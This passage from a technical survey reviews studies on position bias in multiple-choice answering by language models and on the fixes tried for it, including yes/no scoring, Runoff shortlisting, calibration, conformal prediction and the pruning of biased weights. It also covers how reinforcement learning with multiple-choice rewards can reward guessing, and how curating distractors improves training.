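The order of the options cannot matter if the model judges each option alone. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested this on Jev by replacing one choice question with a yes/no question for each option ("Is this the customer's intent?") and choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes". This adds little overhead, because Jev can answer many yes/no questions in one call without them affecting each other.

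The method made the ratio between two options' scores nearly independent of the rest of the list. Adding an option, or padding the list to 128 options, changed the ratio by less than 0.02 nats, whereas adding one option in the ordinary format changed it by 0.2 to 0.5 nats. But Jev's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than in the ordinary format, and the gap widened as the list grew. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9%.

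Tied scores explain little of the loss, since they occurred in only 3.9% of calls and counting every tie as correct would still leave Jev about 7 points behind. The loss more likely occurs because choosing an answer partly depends on comparing the options. In a question about a lost bank card, the labels "card missing" and "card not arrived" can both seem true when judged alone, and only comparing them shows which fits better. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* therefore recommends the ordinary format for picking an answer and yes/no questions for scores that software must compare between different lists. It also suggests using the yes/no scores to break near-ties, but did not test this.

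### Shortlisting, then comparing

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, combined yes/no scoring with rotations in a method called Runoff. The model first judges every option alone, and the method turns the answers into shares of the total odds:

$$f(o) = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid o)}{P(\text{no} \mid o)}, \qquad \pi(o) = \frac{e^{f(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{f(o')}}$$

It keeps the fewest top-ranked options that together hold at least 99% of the total share, with a minimum of three. The model then compares only these options, in every rotation of their ranking. Neither step uses the original order, so that order cannot affect the answer as long as the model gives the same reply to the same request.

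Dropping the low-ranked options matters because their order alone can change a model's choice. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B questions with 20 options and rearranged only the 17 that it had ranked lowest when it judged each option alone, so the top three kept their places and letters. The rearrangement changed 15.3% of the model's answers, almost as many as the 17.8% changed by shuffling the whole list.

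The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on banking requests and newsgroup topics.

| | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by a shuffle, one list (%) | 4.1 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| Answers changed by a shuffle, rotations (%) | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Answers changed by a shuffle, Runoff (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, one list (%) | 95.8 | 84.4 | 73.0 |
| Accuracy, rotations (%) | 96.2 | 84.3 | 74.5 |
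| Accuracy, Runoff (%) | 96.3 | 84.2 | 73.8 |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy. When a model is unsure between two options, their order sometimes leads it to the right one by luck, and making it choose the same option every time removes these lucky answers as well as the unlucky ones. Runoff is faster than rotations on long lists because it compares about four options instead of all of them. For the banking questions with 20 options, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds with Runoff and 308 with rotations. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower.

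Runoff did worst on questions that need reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 1.5 points below rotations with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points below with Gemma 4 12B. Its weak point is the shortlist, which included the correct answer only 90% of the time in the Qwen3-8B tests. The yes/no scores without the second step averaged 63.3% across five datasets and the two models, compared with 69.0% for the full method. This drop is consistent with the loss in Jev.

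Commercial models also became more consistent. Shuffling changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers in the ordinary format and none with Runoff, and its average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.0%. Huang and colleagues also used Runoff in an agent that operates a computer by choosing what to click. The agent solved 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 with one model, and 14 instead of 9 with another, but these differences are too small to rule out chance.

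### Fixes that did not transfer in Laya

Khan and colleagues tested similar fixes on the released version of Laya and on the version they had trained further, and found little benefit. One fix averaged the model's probabilities over ten random orders of the options (five for the pool of 24 labels). The other had the model choose again from a shortlist of its own top options. The table shows each fix's gain over a single pass through the full list.

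| Gain in points | Averaging over orders | Best shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets (K = 12), released model | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| Support tickets (K = 12), further-trained model | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| HR requests (K = 12), released model | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| HR requests (K = 12), further-trained model | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Both combined (K = 24), released model | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Both combined (K = 24), further-trained model | +1.3 | +0.4 |

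The uncertainty interval of every gain included zero. The shortlist figures are also biased upward, because Khan and colleagues picked the best shortlist size using the test questions. Dividing out the model's preference for certain labels changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.6 points. Averaging over ten orders takes ten passes, which is a lot of computation for a gain of about 2 points.

Still, a few hundred questions are too few to detect gains of 1 or 2 points, so these results don't show that the methods are useless. Huang and colleagues also tested Laya, and found gains of 1.6 points from rotations and 1.7 from Runoff across their five datasets. Both studies therefore suggest a small gain. Khan and colleagues built the shortlist from a pass over the full list, so any bias in that pass also affected the shortlist. Runoff avoids this by first judging each option alone.

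The results were worse for methods that adjust probabilities. The first method changes the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident. Khan and colleagues used the support tickets to fit a rule that set the temperature according to K. When they applied the rule to HR requests with 8 to 12 options, the gap between the released model's reported confidence and its accuracy grew by 9.2 points. The two sets of questions needed different corrections, since the best additional factor with 12 options was 4.0 for the support tickets and 1.6 for the HR requests.

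The second method, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers instead of one. The researchers take questions with known answers and find the probability threshold that 90% of the gold answers reach. For a new question, the model returns every option that reaches the threshold. The set should contain the gold answer about 90% of the time if the new questions resemble the old ones.

With the threshold set on support tickets, the further-trained model's option sets contained the gold answer for 94.6% of other support tickets but only 84.1% of HR requests. The released model's sets contained it for 98.6% of HR requests, but they averaged 5.9 of the 12 options, which is too many to be useful. After the threshold was reset with 60 HR requests, the sets contained the gold answer for 87.5% of HR requests with the further-trained model and 92.1% with the released model.

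*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses a set of likely answers as a shortlist and asks the model to choose again from it. The second question should be easier because it has fewer options, but the model can't choose an answer that the set left out. In Khan and colleagues' HR test, the further-trained model could have been right at most 84.1% of the time if it had chosen again from its sets. It already scored about 86% by choosing from the full list.

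Khan and colleagues also raised Laya's token limit for the question and options from 192 to 640. On the pool of 35 labels, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points for the released model and 2.5 points for the further-trained one. Their option-count law had overestimated accuracy there by 8 and 15 points respectively, so the token limit explains little of the error.

### Removing biased weights and adding "I don't know"

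Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, tried to remove position bias from inside the model. They showed a model the same question with its options in different orders and recorded its hidden state each time. They subtracted the average hidden state when the model answered correctly from the average when it answered incorrectly. Since the question stays the same, the difference should mostly reflect the effect of order. They averaged this difference over 32 questions to get a bias vector b.

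The last layer of the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, with one row for each number in the hidden state and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues scored each row i by

$$b_i \sum_j W_{ij}$$

and set the highest-scoring rows to zero. They removed 32 rows in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and 128 in Bloomz 7B. In all, this is about 0.002% of a model's weights, and the model needs no extra computation afterwards.

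Their second method adds "I don't know" to the list, then ignores it and takes the most probable of the original options. The table shows accuracy on ARC. The last column gives the score without either method, when the model writes its answer and a program matches the text to the options.

| Accuracy (%) | Letter scoring | Rows removed | "I don't know" added | Both | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
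| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 | 56.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 41.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 55.2 |

Llama gained 13 points, but its written answers were already right 65.7% of the time. On the other two tests as well, its letter scores with both methods stayed below its plain written scores. The methods seem mostly to have corrected a poor way of reading Llama's answer.

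Removing rows did almost nothing for Mistral on any of the three tests, possibly in part because the scoring formula adds up a row's effect on every token in the vocabulary. A row that raises all tokens equally therefore gets a high score even though it can't change the choice between A and D.

Adding "I don't know" is the more useful of the two, because it takes only one line in the prompt and works on models whose weights are private. It raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC but lowered it slightly on MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU. Choi and colleagues suggest that it gives the model an option to choose when it is unsure. Llama tended to choose the last option, so adding a new last option that the program ignores may also help by absorbing some of that preference. The wording matters a great deal, since Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 46.4% to 9.7% when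 the added option read "I know the answer".

### Undeserved rewards in training

Training can improve reliability more than prompting can. However, fine-tuning on "None of the above" made models worse at ordinary questions, and after training a model to resist hidden instructions, researchers tested it only on instructions it had already seen. Guo, Ge and colleagues studied a more general kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several responses to a question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer matches the answer key. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

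Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade this way, but a model can earn the reward with bad reasoning. It might confuse two diseases, guess between the options and happen to choose the right one. Training would then reinforce the confusion. Guo, Ge and colleagues split the chance of such an undeserved reward into two parts, one from guessing and one from weak distractors:

$$P(\text{undeserved reward}) = P(\text{flawed reasoning}) \times \left[(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{K}\right]$$

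Here λ is the weight of blind guessing when the reasoning is flawed, and s is how often the model otherwise chooses the gold answer because the distractors are weak. Only the guessing part depends on K.

Suppose the reasoning is flawed in 60% of responses, λ is 0.5 and s is 0.4. With four options, 19.5% of all responses get an undeserved reward. Adding six more options of the same quality lowers this to 15%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones harder to reject, so that s falls to 0.1, lowers it to 10.5%.

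To measure how often responses actually got an undeserved reward, the researchers had a language model check the reasoning in several hundred responses, and people then verified its judgements. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten.

### Training on one list length and testing on another

Reducing undeserved rewards did not always improve the model, because models adapted to the number of options they saw in training. Guo, Ge and colleagues trained each copy of a model on MMLU-Pro questions with a fixed number of options, then tested it on questions with several different numbers of options. The table shows results for the copies trained with the fewest and the most options.

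| Accuracy (%) | Tested with K = 2 | Tested with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with K = 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with K = 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained with K = 2 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained with K = 10 | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 81.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with K = 2 | 86.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with K = 10 | 83.8 | 67.9 |

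Each model did better with the number of options it had trained on, and accuracy generally fell further as the gap between the training and test numbers grew. Training on too few options usually did more harm than training on too many. One cause was that models trained on two options still chose A and B too often when the researchers spread the right answers evenly over ten positions.

One simple remedy is to train on questions with different numbers of options. This gave Llama nearly the same average accuracy as training on its best single number of options (66.0% against 66.1%) and left Qwen2-7B less than half a point below its best. Another is to add options to the training questions. When each model wrote eight extra distractors for its two-option training questions, accuracy on ten-option tests rose by 3.7 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen2-7B. Llama still did 2.5 points better when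 it trained on the original ten options.

### One strong distractor against many weak ones

By the formula for undeserved rewards, one strong distractor can reduce them more than many weak ones. If λ is 0.5 and 60% of responses contain flawed reasoning, a single distractor that lowers s to 0.1 gives an undeserved reward rate of 18%, even though a blind guess is right half the time. Nine weak distractors that leave s at 0.8 give a rate of 27%.

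Guo, Ge and colleagues tested how much distractor strength matters by reducing ten-option questions to two options. They sampled eight responses per question to measure each distractor's strength, then kept the weakest distractor, a random one or the strongest one. They trained the model on these two-option questions and tested it on ten-option questions.

| Accuracy with K = 10 (%) | Weakest distractor kept | Random distractor kept | Strongest distractor kept | All nine kept |
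|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 50.1 |

Training with the strongest distractor beat training with the weakest by 4 to 7 points. With the weakest one, the models soon answered many training questions correctly on every attempt and wrote shorter responses, so they had little left to learn from. But the strongest distractor was less than 1 point better than a random one, and training with all nine was better than either. That last comparison also changes the list length, which favours the copies trained on ten options. The experiment shows that a very weak distractor wastes a training question, but it doesn't directly test the claim that one strong distractor beats many weak ones, since no copy trained on nine weak ones.

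A distractor's strength also depends on the model. Distractors that were strong for DeepSeek-V3.1 helped the two small models less than those that were strong for the small models themselves, and no more than random ones.

### Rewriting the distractors or removing them

Some developers avoid the problem by not using multiple-choice questions. The Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 teams discarded them or turned them into open-ended questions, which are much harder to answer by luck. But a question that begins "Which of the following" often makes no sense without its options, and a model that rewrites questions can change their meaning. Removing the options also discards distractors that experts wrote to expose particular mistakes.

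Guo, Ge and colleagues kept the format and improved the options with a method they call Iterative Distractor Curation:

1. Remove the distractors that the model never chooses.
2. Have a language model write replacements, and keep those that the model sometimes chooses.
3. When the list is full, write one new candidate and put it in place of the weakest distractor if it is stronger.
4. Repeat for seven rounds, then use the version with the most effective distractors and the lowest accuracy.

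They trained the models on medical exam questions from MedQA and tested them on five medical tests. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Options removed | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9 | 50.9 |
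| Rewritten by a model as open-ended questions | 40.4 | 50.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions with curated distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

The gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are relative to the untrained models. Curation added 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama over training on the original questions, and 1.7 and 1.0 over the best open-ended version. The comparison with open-ended training also favours curation, because four of the five tests are multiple-choice and the same researchers had shown that models do better on the format they trained on. On PubMedQA, the one test with short answers, Llama scored 77.6% after curation and between 78.3% and 78.8% after open-ended training, while Qwen again did best with curation, at 74.0%.

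A check with three training runs doesn't show how large the advantage over ordinary training is, because its baseline scores are almost exactly those of the untrained models in the main results. That baseline, labelled as training on the original questions, averaged 39.3% for Qwen and 48.6% for Llama. A separate test on law questions from MMLU-Pro is more convincing. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 61.7% before training, 68.3% after training on the original questions and 71.1% after curation, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

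Curation took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. The model being trained can also write its own distractors, and these worked about as well as those from larger models.

The procedure measures a distractor's strength by how often the model chooses it, so it can also pick out second right answers. A separate check by a language model covered every new distractor and caught cases such as "Thiamine" where the gold answer was "Vitamin B1". In 4.4% of 5,000 questions, at least one candidate meant the same as the gold answer. But the checker was told to reject a distractor only if it was identical in meaning to the gold answer. A different answer that is also correct would pass, and training would then penalise the model for choosing it.

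The measurement is also noisy. In the paper's own example, a question about a heart murmur, the model had never chosen any of the three original distractors. The procedure replaced all three, but after four successful rounds it had produced the same three descriptions, word for word, and now counted them as effective.
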